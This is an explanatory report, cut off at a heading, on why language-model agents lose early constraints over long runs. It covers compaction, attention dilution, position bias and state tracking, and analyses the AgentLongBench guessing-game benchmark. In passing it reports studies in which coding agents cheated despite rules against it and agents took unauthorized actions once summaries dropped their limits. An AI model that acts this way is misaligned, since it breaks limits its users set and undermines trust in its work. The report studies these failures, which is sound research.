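# How language-model agents lose early constraints in long interactions, and the tests that show why

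## What it means for an agent to lose an early constraint

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The model receives text and produces more text. When its output contains a request to search for flights, run a command or send an email, the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces more text. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

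People usually give an agent its rules near the start, such as how much it may spend, which files to leave alone, and what to ask about before acting. A constraint is any such rule or limit, or any established fact, that later actions must respect until someone changes or withdraws it. Agents that run for dozens or hundreds of steps sometimes break constraints set at the beginning of the run. This is hard to study because several different faults can cause an agent to break the same rule.

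### How the context grows and shrinks

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it has only its context, the text it receives with each call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this text builds up in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the entire prompt again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so an early instruction stays in the same place, word for word, while more and more text accumulates after it.

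One tool call with its result, or one message with the reply to it, makes a turn. (Bolin uses the word more widely, for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which may take in hundreds of tool calls.)

Every item in a Codex prompt also has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. In decreasing order of weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A system message holds standing instructions from whoever runs the model or the application, and it normally opens the context. A written rule in any role can make the model more likely to comply, but it can't guarantee compliance. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its own coding agent, Claude treats the instruction files that users write for it as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to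 install a hook, a small program that runs before the tool call.

The context has a maximum length, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. The system message, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's new output all count toward it. A larger window takes longer to fill, but accuracy and recall still fall as the token count rises, an effect that engineers call context rot. Removing text during a long run therefore helps both to keep the context within the window and to limit this decline.

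Agents usually handle a long history through compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version, most often a summary written by a model. Codex compacts once the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model's summary of the conversation became the new input. The later version returns a list of items, including an encrypted one, so it is hard for an outside observer to check by reading the list whether a particular rule survived.

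What survives compaction depends on what the summarizer selects. According to Anthropic's engineering guide, the model in Claude Code keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and discards redundant tool output. The guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose context "whose importance only becomes apparent later". A spending limit that the user mentioned once, long before the agent came near it, is one example. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that prohibitions are especially easy to lose, because a progress summary can hold everything the agent needs to continue its task while leaving out what it must not do. The agent then continues smoothly, with no sign of the loss in the next few turns.

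Whether a constraint survives compaction also depends on where it was stored. According to Anthropic's page on Claude Code's context window, the program reloads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders enter the message history when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarizes them along with the rest of that history. Limits that a user types into the chat are summarized too, and either kind can be lost. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarization prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs.

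Retention is whether the constraint is still in the context after compaction, and compliance is whether the model's output or action obeys it. An agent can violate a constraint that is fully retained, or happen to obey one that is no longer in its context.

The other way to remove text from the context is to use external memory, a separate store from which the program fetches selected records when the agent needs them. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files. The model requests an operation (view, create, edit, delete), and the application performs it and returns the outcome to the context as a tool result. For long runs, Anthropic suggests combining the two methods, so that compaction keeps the context small and the files preserve whatever must survive the summary. The agent can still lose a constraint, because it has to write the constraint down, later open the right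 file so that the constraint can affect its next action, and then obey it.

### Two uses of "memory fragmentation"

Researchers have a name for trouble of this sort, but they use it for two different things.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from a long guessing game, uses "early constraints" to mean constraints scattered over many short turns. In one of its formats the tool replies are brief, so a history of a given length runs to hundreds of rounds. This format tests whether an agent can track the state of the game, keeping an up-to-date record of what is true as each turn changes it, "without losing early constraints". When the models read the full history, every clue is still in their input, but the clues are far apart.

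*SGMem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from psychology and applies it to the external memory of a chat assistant whose past conversations no longer fit in the context window. The memory store contains the raw dialogue along with summaries, extracted facts and "insights" that a model has derived from it. Information about one topic ends up scattered across unconnected records, so a search finds some of them and misses others. To connect these records, the system splits the dialogue into sentences, links those with similar meanings, and follows the links from whatever matches the user's question. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about earlier conversations, this raised accuracy from 68% to 73% when the system used the same kinds of record and retrieved ten items of each. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, the gain was under half a percentage point. Both benchmarks measure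 recall, not whether an agent stays within a limit when it acts.

The model in the guessing game fails to put together text it already has, whereas the model in the chat assistant never receives the text. Better search would therefore help the assistant but not an agent whose context already contains its whole history. From here on, this report uses "memory fragmentation" as Fang and colleagues do, to mean failure to hold together constraints scattered over many turns of an interaction.

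Broader labels are also in circulation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026)

One study of where long agent runs break down classifies the loss of user instructions such as "never modify production" as "catastrophic forgetting". This category covers several possible causes: a limited context window, poor retrieval from memory, and interference between new and old information. Grouping them is reasonable in a catalogue of failures, but an engineer can't tell from the label which cause to fix.

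### One overspent trip, five explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip and says at turn 1 that it may cost at most $900 in total. The agent makes one booking for $340 and another for $310. At turn 60 it books a hotel for $280. The trip now costs $930, $30 over the limit.

Fang and colleagues designed their tasks to distinguish three kinds of error, any of which could have produced this hotel booking. In a local retrieval error, the model misses or misreads a needed fact that sits in one identifiable place. Here the agent wrongly takes the cap to be $990, but its reasoning from there is sound. It adds the prices correctly, finds that the $930 total is less than $990, and books.

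In a calculation deficit, the model has the right premises but combines them incorrectly. For example, the agent correctly reads the $900 cap and all three prices, but gets the wrong total, $830, when it adds the prices.

In a logical inconsistency, the agent gets the facts and the arithmetic right but acts against them. For example, it writes that the cap is $900 and that the total will be $930, then books the hotel.

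Two other cases look the same on the credit card statement. In one, the constraint is no longer in the context. For example, compaction at turn 40 may have reduced the history to a note that two bookings are complete and a hotel is outstanding. The booking then broke no rule in the text the model received. In the other, the model would not have obeyed the constraint even at turn 1. If the user's first message had contained both the cap and a request for a $930 package, the agent would have booked that too, so it did not lose the constraint over the sixty turns. This second case is plausible. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and the main file loads at the start of a session.

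The five explanations can overlap. An agent can misread the cap and also get the sum wrong. A model that ignores the cap at turn 1 may well write out both figures as it does so, which makes it logically inconsistent from the start. The figures a model writes down are also only moderate evidence of what led to its action, so a diagnosis of logical inconsistency is always a little less certain than it appears from the transcript.

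Memory fragmentation is a proposed cause of such errors. This diagnosis would be right if the agent could report the spending cap and each price when asked for them separately, and could add the prices and compare the total with the cap when all the figures appeared together, but still overspent when the same figures were spread over sixty turns.

### Why a final score is not enough

A benchmark that checks only whether the trip stayed under $900 records the same failure in all five cases. It can also record a success when nothing in the agent's context mentions the cap, as it would have here if the hotel had cost $240 and brought the total to $890.

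More detailed questions do not necessarily show why an agent failed. The Weighted Summation task in *AgentLongBench* asks for the difference between the weighted scores of two rounds of the game. Fang and colleagues describe it as a test of both retrieval and computation, so the score alone cannot show whether a wrong number came from a misread round or from bad arithmetic.

A test first needs an early baseline, which is the same decision with the same figures, made before the interaction has become long. If the agent overspends about as often at turn 2 as at turn 60, the length of the interaction is not the cause. For example, the coding agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) worked under three rules against cheating, and the first compaction summary dropped about one of the three on average. The agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction,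 so the lost rules cannot explain why the cheating began, though their loss may have contributed to it later.

A baseline alone cannot show why an agent lost a constraint, because turn 60 differs from turn 2 in many ways: the context is longer, the cap is further back, more tool output lies in between, and compaction may have occurred. The test therefore also needs a comparison that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Ying and colleagues did this for retention by running agents on the same tasks with compacted histories and varying whether the summary kept the constraints. Agents took unauthorized actions in 0% of runs when the summary kept them and in 87% when it did not. Both groups worked from summaries, so compaction itself cannot explain the difference.

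*AdaPlanBench* (2026) tests planning under constraints that agents discover when their plans violate them. In one condition, the agent receives its normal history plus a list of every constraint disclosed so far. The history already contains those constraints, so the list cannot improve results by restoring missing information. Any improvement might come from gathering the constraints in one place or from repeating them, and the comparison does not separate the two.

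The equivalent changes can show why the agent overspent on the trip. If the agent declines the hotel when the cap is restated just before the booking, it had either misread the cap or never received it, and checking the context would show which. If it declines when given only the correct total of $930, it had miscalculated. If it books the hotel even with the cap and the total next to each other, neither misreading nor arithmetic explains the failure, and the run at turn 1 shows whether the agent ever obeyed the cap.

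## What the design of language models predicts

Most of the models that run agents are transformers, a type of neural network that computes each new token from all the tokens in its context. Researchers have found several features of this design that could make a model stop following an early constraint even though the text is still in its context. They disagree about whether the cause is the amount of text, the position of the constraint within it, or the number of changes since the constraint was given.

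### How attention spreads thin

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Information passes from one token to another only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. To process a token, a head computes a score for how well that token matches each token up to that point. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all those tokens.

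Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a share. Suppose that the token holding the $900 cap scores D higher than each of n other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

e^D / (e^D + n)

With D = 8, the weight is about 0.75 when there are 1,000 other tokens, 0.23 when there are 10,000 and 0.03 when there are 100,000. At 100,000, the cap still scores far above everything else, but 97% of the average comes from other text. To keep the weight at 0.75, D must equal the natural logarithm of 3n, which is 12.6 at 100,000 tokens and rises by 2.3 with each further tenfold increase.

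Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds a fixed spread, no token's weight can exceed e^spread / n, so every weight shrinks toward zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. They also prove that the gap is bounded in this way in an ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary. They then trained a small network with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Dilution was probably not the only cause of the decline, because the head sometimes gave the top score to the wrong item on sets far larger than those in training.

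How soon this matters in a real language model depends on the spread. On about 4,000 tokens of code, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.8, no token in a context of 100,000 can receive more than about 0.3% of the weight. But the spread varies widely between heads. The sharpest head in Gemma 2B had a spread of 14.8, so the bound has no effect on it until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens. The sharpest in Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.7. A model may need only a few heads to attend to the cap, so the average spread is a poor guide to whether the model loses it. The theorem guarantees that attention eventually becomes diluted, but not that this happens at the context lengths agents reach.

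Developers can also make the scores grow with context length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that multiplying scores by log n is the critical rate. With less scaling, the tokens' vectors collapse toward a single direction, and with more, tokens stop exchanging information. Log n is the natural choice because, in the formula above, it turns a gap of g into g log n and the weight into n^g / (n^g + n), which doesn't fall as the context grows if g is at least 1. The paper notes that the Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, already scale attention this way. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes Scalable Softmax, in which each head learns its own multiple of log n. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports large gains on long-context tasks from training with sharper attention.

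However, Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the scale a head needs to sharpen its attention enough depends on how many tokens score close to the top, and that it can range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Agents may well need a scale near the top of this range, because sixty turns of travel searches contain hundreds of prices, and each resembles the $900 cap more closely than ordinary prose does.

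Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems with irrelevant tokens and then masked those tokens, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still dropped. Dilution can't explain that drop, because the masked tokens couldn't draw attention away from the evidence.

### Falling attention to the system prompt

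In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between attention and lost instructions in chatbots. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round they swapped the latest user message for a probe question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It even began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

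Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost flat while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would fall with every new token, whoever wrote it. The researchers explain the pattern geometrically. Under their assumptions, the vectors of text that the model generates stay within the narrow region that the prompt's vectors occupy, while text from someone else introduces new directions. On this view, the amount of outside text matters more than the total length. Tool results are also outside text, so an agent that reads a lot and writes little should be especially exposed to this drop, although the experiment included no tools.

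Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a co-occurrence. Their plot shows one attention head out of 1,024, and it comes from LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. A more basic problem is that attention weight alone doesn't measure influence. A token contributes its weight multiplied by its vector to a head's output, so a token with a small weight and a large vector can contribute more than one with a large weight and a small vector. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that a model's deeper layers put up to 32.9% of their attention on the system prompt while it solved mathematics problems. This is a known pattern called an attention sink, in which heads place spare weight on the first tokens, so the high weight doesn't show that the model was relying heavily on its instructions.

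Changing how much attention a model gives its system prompt provides better evidence of attention's effect than observing it does. Li and colleagues built a method, split-softmax, that raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest. With a power of one half, for example, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages, adjusting both methods so that they reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well overall, but repetition worked better in the later rounds. So more attention to a rule can produce more compliance. This doesn't show that less attention caused the drift, because extra attention could improve compliance even if the drift had another cause.

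### Where the rule sits

The dilution formula does not include a token's position in the context, but real models are sensitive to position. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. If this U-shaped pattern carries over to long interactions, a model would follow a constraint given at turn 1 more reliably than one the user adds at turn 30, when turn 30 falls in the middle of the context.

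Later measurements show less of an advantage for the beginning of the input. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favor the most recent text, and that in long inputs they often recall a fact from the middle better than one from the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) offers a way to reconcile this with the earlier findings. When the input fills up to about half of the context window, recall is markedly worse for facts in the middle than for those at either end. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning fades, and recall depends on how close a fact is to the end. An early constraint would then start with an advantage and lose it as the run went on. If the same proportion held for a window of one million tokens, the change would come at around 500,000, and an agent that compacts its history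 sooner would never reach that point.

*Lost at the End* (2026) cites work showing that the direction of the bias varies between model families. The paper itself finds a bias toward the beginning in question answering that combines images and text.

There are two explanations of the U-shape, and both may be right. The first is architectural. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a position bias for untrained networks with random weights. It builds on earlier proofs that causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, favors the beginning, and that residual connections, which carry each token's vector forward from layer to layer, favor the end. The second explanation is training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu and colleagues', produced the curve by training models on a mixture of tasks, some requiring recall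 over long distances and some over short ones. It concludes that models adapt to the demands of their data and don't truly lose the information. *Found in the Middle* (2024) supports the claim that the information isn't lost, since correcting the purely positional part of attention allowed a model to find facts in the middle that it had missed.

### Keeping track of a changing state

To follow the $900 cap, an agent has to look it up. Other constraints depend on a state that changes during the run. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that transformers are much worse at maintaining such a state than at looking things up.

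In a single pass, a transformer processes all the tokens in its context in parallel, and information moves only upward through the layers. Suppose one message changes the state and a later message changes it again. The second change starts from the result of the first, so the model must compute it in a higher layer. If every change depends on the one before, each needs at least one more layer, and a long enough series of changes needs more layers than the model has.

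*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) turned this into a formal limit by showing that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the shell game, which requires tracking one of five objects through a long series of swaps, as a problem that probably lies outside this class. The proof depends on the widely held conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer.

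If a user told an agent never to restart the server with the customer records, and administrators then kept swapping the servers' names, the agent would have to track the swaps, as in a shell game. The overspent trip is different because a sum comes out the same in any order, and constant-depth circuits can add a list of numbers. The limit therefore does not explain why an agent would lose track of three prices.

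Merrill and colleagues trained small models to predict the results of short programs. The transformer's accuracy at tracking swaps fell quickly as the number of swaps rose, but it retrieved one bit from a long list almost perfectly. A recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries a state of fixed size forward, tracked the swaps almost perfectly but retrieved the right bit only 83% of the time from a list of 64 and 68% from a list of 128. A hybrid of the two did well at both tasks. A good score on a recall test is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a changing state.

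The limit is less restrictive for runs of realistic length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. Neighboring changes are combined into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 64 swaps take six rounds. With their construction, 32 layers are enough for a sequence of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a close match to this pairing procedure in language models they had trained on swaps. For a large model tracking a few hundred changes, the open question is therefore whether training has taught it the procedure for that kind of state.

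A model can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes input at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, so the text serves as a recurrent state. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, including one that tracks the shell game. An agent that notes after every swap which server now holds the records can look up its latest note instead of working through all the swaps again.

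A model can write something down and still fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues describe a case where Gemini 3, asked to think of a number, chose 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Notes can also preserve mistakes, because models tend to imitate their own earlier outputs. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to train this tendency away.

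### Does the loss keep growing?

*StateGate* (2026) states the dilution account as a formal assumption: the probability that an agent acts on a given statement never rises as the context grows, and it tends to zero. The paper does not measure this decay. When several rules apply at once, *StateGate* multiplies their probabilities. The same multiplication gives a baseline for memory fragmentation. The trip involves four facts, the cap and three prices. If an agent picks up each fact with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it has all four only 81% of the time. Scattered facts would therefore lower the success rate even if the model had no special trouble combining them, so a test of fragmentation has to show a larger loss than this.

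Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to it in *Drift No More?* and report that drift levels off. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that each of three open models assigned to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They did this on a rewriting task with fixed rules and in simulated customer conversations. The difference fluctuated without growing steadily. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%, and scores from an AI judge rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

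This is decent evidence against runaway drift over short conversations, but the theory offered to explain it has weaker support. Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls the model back whenever it strays. They point out that the larger the difference at one turn, the more it tends to fall by the next, with fitted slopes of −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 without reminders. But pure noise around a constant average would produce a slope of −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. With reminders, the slope for the smallest Llama model was −2.44, which taken literally describes swings that get bigger every turn. The estimated resting level for the larger Llama model was also slightly higher with reminders (15.7) than without (14.8).

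The conversations were also short, at eight to ten turns. In the rewriting task, later messages asked for a more conversational style than the original rules allowed, so some of the "drift" may have been the model following the newer request. A flat stretch also does not rule out dilution, because in the formula above each additional thousand tokens has a smaller effect than the previous thousand, so the curve flattens as it approaches zero. Distinguishing that from a stable plateau requires a much longer run and a direct measure of compliance.

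### What each account predicts

Suppose again that the user gives the cap at turn 1 and the agent decides about the hotel at turn 60. If dilution is the cause, the harm should depend on the number of competing tokens. Five turns with very long tool results should do as much harm as sixty short turns with the same total length, and text full of prices should do more harm than blank space. Restating the cap once should help only a little, wherever the copy goes, because at 100,000 tokens a second copy with the same score raises the combined weight from 0.03 to 0.06. The pattern that Li and colleagues saw in their chatbots instead predicts that two runs of equal length will differ according to how much of the text came from outside the model.

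If position is the cause, a reminder just before the booking should undo most of the loss, because it repeats the cap where models recall text best. The number of turns should again make no difference at a fixed length. But in a window more than half full, extra text should do more harm after the cap than before it, whereas if dilution is the cause, its placement should not matter.

If models lose constraints because of a limit on state tracking, irrelevant text should not cause errors, however long it is, but each change to the state should make errors more likely. Ten turns with ten swaps of server names should be harder than sixty turns with two. Repeating the original rule should not help, since the model still has it. Telling the model the current state, such as which name the protected server has now, should help, and so should having it write that down after each swap.

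*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions fade while requirements in the same context hold. The accounts above, as they stand, give no reason to expect this difference.

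## A benchmark built from a long guessing game

If dilution or position explains why models lose early constraints, the number of turns should make no difference at a fixed context length. *AgentLongBench*, which Fang and colleagues released in January 2026, allows this comparison by presenting one game in two formats of the same length, one with many short turns and the other with a few very long ones. Its questions are meant to separate misreading, miscalculation and faulty logic.

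### How the game works

The game resembles twenty questions, played with Pokémon, the creatures of a video game series. The program secretly picks one, and the player tries to name it. After each wrong guess, the player gets feedback comparing each attribute of the guess with that of the hidden Pokémon. In a sample log, the player first guesses Kakuna, and the feedback marks both of its types, Bug and Poison, as wrong. In round 11, the player guesses Kirlia and learns that its base stats of 278, a measure of overall strength, are too low.

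Between guesses, the player uses a tool to query a database. After the Kakuna guess, it searches for every Pokémon that is neither Bug nor Poison and doesn't have the ability Shed Skin. The tool returns a long alphabetical list that starts with Abomasnow and Abra. The Kirlia guess rules out the Psychic and Fairy types, so the next list skips Abra, a Psychic type, and goes from Abomasnow to Absol.

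A rule-based simulator, not a language model, chooses the queries and guesses in these games. Fang and colleagues deliberately make it play badly, because a perfect player would find the answer long before the log was long enough to be useful. The simulator works from a limited window of recent conditions, drops older ones with a set probability, randomly leaves some attributes out of its queries, and occasionally relaxes a condition to explore.

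The simulator's forgetting also makes the early rounds matter. Because it drops conditions from its queries, later tool replies include candidates that earlier replies had ruled out, so a reader has to combine the replies to find the answer. If the simulator applied every clue in every query, its latest tool reply would reflect the whole history, and a reader could ignore the earlier ones.

To make a test from the log, the program cuts it to one of eight lengths, from 32,000 tokens to 4 million, keeping only whole rounds, and adds a question at the end. The tested model receives the log as though it contained the model's own past messages and tool results.

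Half of the questions use real names. In the other half, symbols such as Item_29A and Attr_B replace every name, but the structure of the game stays the same. A model that has read about Pokémon in training may be able to guess a third-generation Grass type from a few clues, without using most of the history, but it can't do that with symbols. The two formats and two vocabularies make four sets, each with 200 questions at each length, for a total of 6,400.

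### Many short turns or a few long ones

In the concise format, the tool returns only the items that satisfy every condition in a query. Fang and colleagues use this format, which has hundreds of short rounds, to test for memory fragmentation.

In the verbose format, the tool returns a separate, unfiltered list for each condition. One query in a sample log includes conditions on type, base stats and generation, among others. The reply lists about 140 Grass types, then more than 850 Pokémon with base stats above 220, then about 135 from the third generation. Such a round uses far more tokens, so fewer rounds fit. After the first guess, 2,009 rounds remain in the concise sample and 259 in the verbose one. The verbose format is meant to test whether a model can handle dense information within a single turn.

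### The eight questions

Fang and colleagues sort their questions into three groups. Three questions test whether a model can recall details from machine-generated tool replies. Four concern the feedback after each guess and test whether the model can track the state of the game. The last, Intersection, asks for the hidden item and tests logical set operations. The table matches each question to the error it is best suited to expose.

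| Question | What the model has to work out | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Count Frequency (Tool) | How often an item appears in the tool reply of one given round | Local retrieval error |
| Find Duplicates | Whether an item appears in the tool replies of both of two given rounds | Local retrieval error, in either of two places |
| Find Target Offsets | Which two items come right after the first occurrence of a given item in one round's reply | Local retrieval error |
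| Count Correctness | How many attributes the guess got right in one given round | Local retrieval error |
| Count Frequency (Env) | How often an attribute value appears in the feedback of all rounds | Memory fragmentation |
| Find Round with Largest Value | Which round's feedback contains the highest value of a numerical attribute | Memory fragmentation |
| Weighted Summation | The difference between the weighted scores of two given rounds | Calculation deficit |
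| Intersection | Which item satisfies all the conditions | Logical inconsistency and, in the concise format, memory fragmentation |

Intersection is a different task in each format. In the concise format, the model has to combine tool replies from the whole history, while in the verbose format it only has to combine the lists within one round's reply. A difference in Intersection scores between the formats therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

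The eight questions test whether a model knows what happened in the game and what follows from it, not whether it complies with a constraint. A model could answer all of them correctly and still overspend a travel budget. The hidden item never changes, and no clue is withdrawn. The order of the rounds does not affect a count or an intersection, so the depth limit on transformers does not explain failures on these questions.

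### Two worked examples

Suppose a concise log has three rounds, in which the tool returns {A, B, C, D}, {B, C, E} and {C, D, E}. The hidden item is C, because only C appears in all three lists. All three are needed to identify it. Without the first, C and E remain; without the second, C and D; without the third, B and C.

A model that loses one list and picks at random between the two remaining candidates is still right half the time, so some correct answers will come from an incomplete history. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. If the model answers D, it may have lost the second list, the only one without D. It may have misread the C in that list as a D, which would make D the only item common to all three lists. Or it may have read every list correctly and still named D, which would be a logical inconsistency.

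Real logs contain many more lists, and losing one may do less harm. Fang and colleagues check that all the lists together leave exactly one item, and that each list is long enough to keep the task difficult. Neither check ensures that every list is needed to find that item. Two Intersection questions of the same length can therefore depend on very different numbers of rounds.

Weighted Summation assigns points to attributes, including 6 for type, 5 for ability and 4 for base stats. Suppose a round earns an attribute's points when the feedback marks that attribute correct. In round 12, type and base stats are correct, so the score is 6 + 4 = 10. In round 47, only ability is correct, so the score is 5. The answer is the difference between the two scores, 10 - 5 = 5.

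If a model answers 6, it may have added 6 and 4 and got 11, which is a calculation deficit. Or it may have made a local retrieval error by misreading round 12 and crediting the ability instead of the base stats, which gives 6 + 5 = 11 and the same answer. Two misreadings can also cancel out. If the model misses the type in round 12 and wrongly credits the base stats in round 47, the scores are 4 and 9, and the difference is 5, which is correct.

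### Scores at the same length

Fang and colleagues report how GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did at 128,000 tokens.

| Format | Questions about | Adequate context length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool replies | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Tool replies | 11,440 | 25.3% |

GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher on questions about feedback with a few long turns than with many short ones, but 11 points lower on questions about tool replies. The second difference is less certain. At this length, each format has 150 questions of each type, half with real names and half with symbols. If each percentage in the table pools both vocabularies, the 95% margin of error on a difference is between 10 and 11 points, which is about half the gap on feedback but nearly the whole gap on tool replies.

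Fang and colleagues explain the pattern with a measure they call adequate context length, the number of tokens a model must read to find and assemble the evidence for one question. They compute it from the log alone, so it doesn't depend on how any model answers. In the verbose format, the feedback is brief and comes in few rounds, so a model answering a question about it can skip the long tool replies. To answer a question about the tool replies, the model has to search lists of hundreds of names. In all four rows, accuracy falls as adequate context length rises. The largest value is only about 9% of the context, so total length is a poor guide to how much a model must read to answer a question.

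The paper concludes from this that dense tool output is a bigger problem for agents than memory fragmentation. But it compares different questions, and finding the two names that follow a given name in a list of 850 would be hard in any format. Four averages from one model are also little evidence for a general explanation, since four numbers in random order would fall into this order one time in 24.

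### How much of the gap is fragmentation?

The 21-point gap on feedback may not be due to fragmentation, so it isn't clear evidence against the idea that only length matters. The formats also differ in how much feedback they contain, because a concise log has more rounds. This gives the model more items to count in Count Frequency (Env) and more numbers to compare in Find Round with Largest Value. As with the four facts of the trip, more items mean more chances to miss one, with or without fragmentation.

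Dilution could also produce the gap. A concise log is full of nearly identical feedback messages that compete for attention, while a verbose log is mostly lists of names, which look nothing like feedback.

Count Correctness gives the fairest comparison because it concerns one given round in either format, so the amount of evidence stays about the same while the number of other rounds changes. A gap on this question alone would show a local retrieval error, in which many similar turns make one turn harder to find. It would not show whether models have trouble combining facts they can find.

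Adequate context length doesn't resolve this, because it combines the amount of evidence with its spread. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Evidence scope is the share of the context that evidence occupies. Evidence dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. The paper also measures reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of steps where each depends on the previous step's result.

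A Weighted Summation question about the first and last rounds of a log has a tiny scope, a dispersion close to 1 and a depth of three, because the model must look up the feedback, total the points and subtract. A concise Intersection question can have a much larger scope but a depth of only two, because the model can look up all the lists independently before combining them. A single token count can't represent both kinds of difficulty.

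Qin and colleagues gathered 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and tested four models from 2026. They estimated how accuracy changed with each property while the others stayed fixed. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task was associated with a drop of 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.7 for context length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. The drop for context length was larger when the evidence was spread out (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1 points).

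This is the better evidence that spread itself matters, but the effects are much smaller than the gaps in *AgentLongBench*. One reason may be that questions from the same source don't differ much in how their evidence is arranged. The results are also correlations, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, and some are uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with a larger scope, and the two models that estimated reasoning depth gave the same figure for only 66% of questions.

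An experiment can avoid the problem by changing one property at a time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) sets task length by the number of hidden slots and, separately, difficulty by a budget of decoys. The accuracy of 13 models fell as either the number of slots or the decoy budget increased. *AgentLongBench* could similarly keep the rounds of evidence and the total length fixed, and vary only whether the filler between rounds came as one long tool reply or a hundred short ones.

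### Reading and arithmetic in one score

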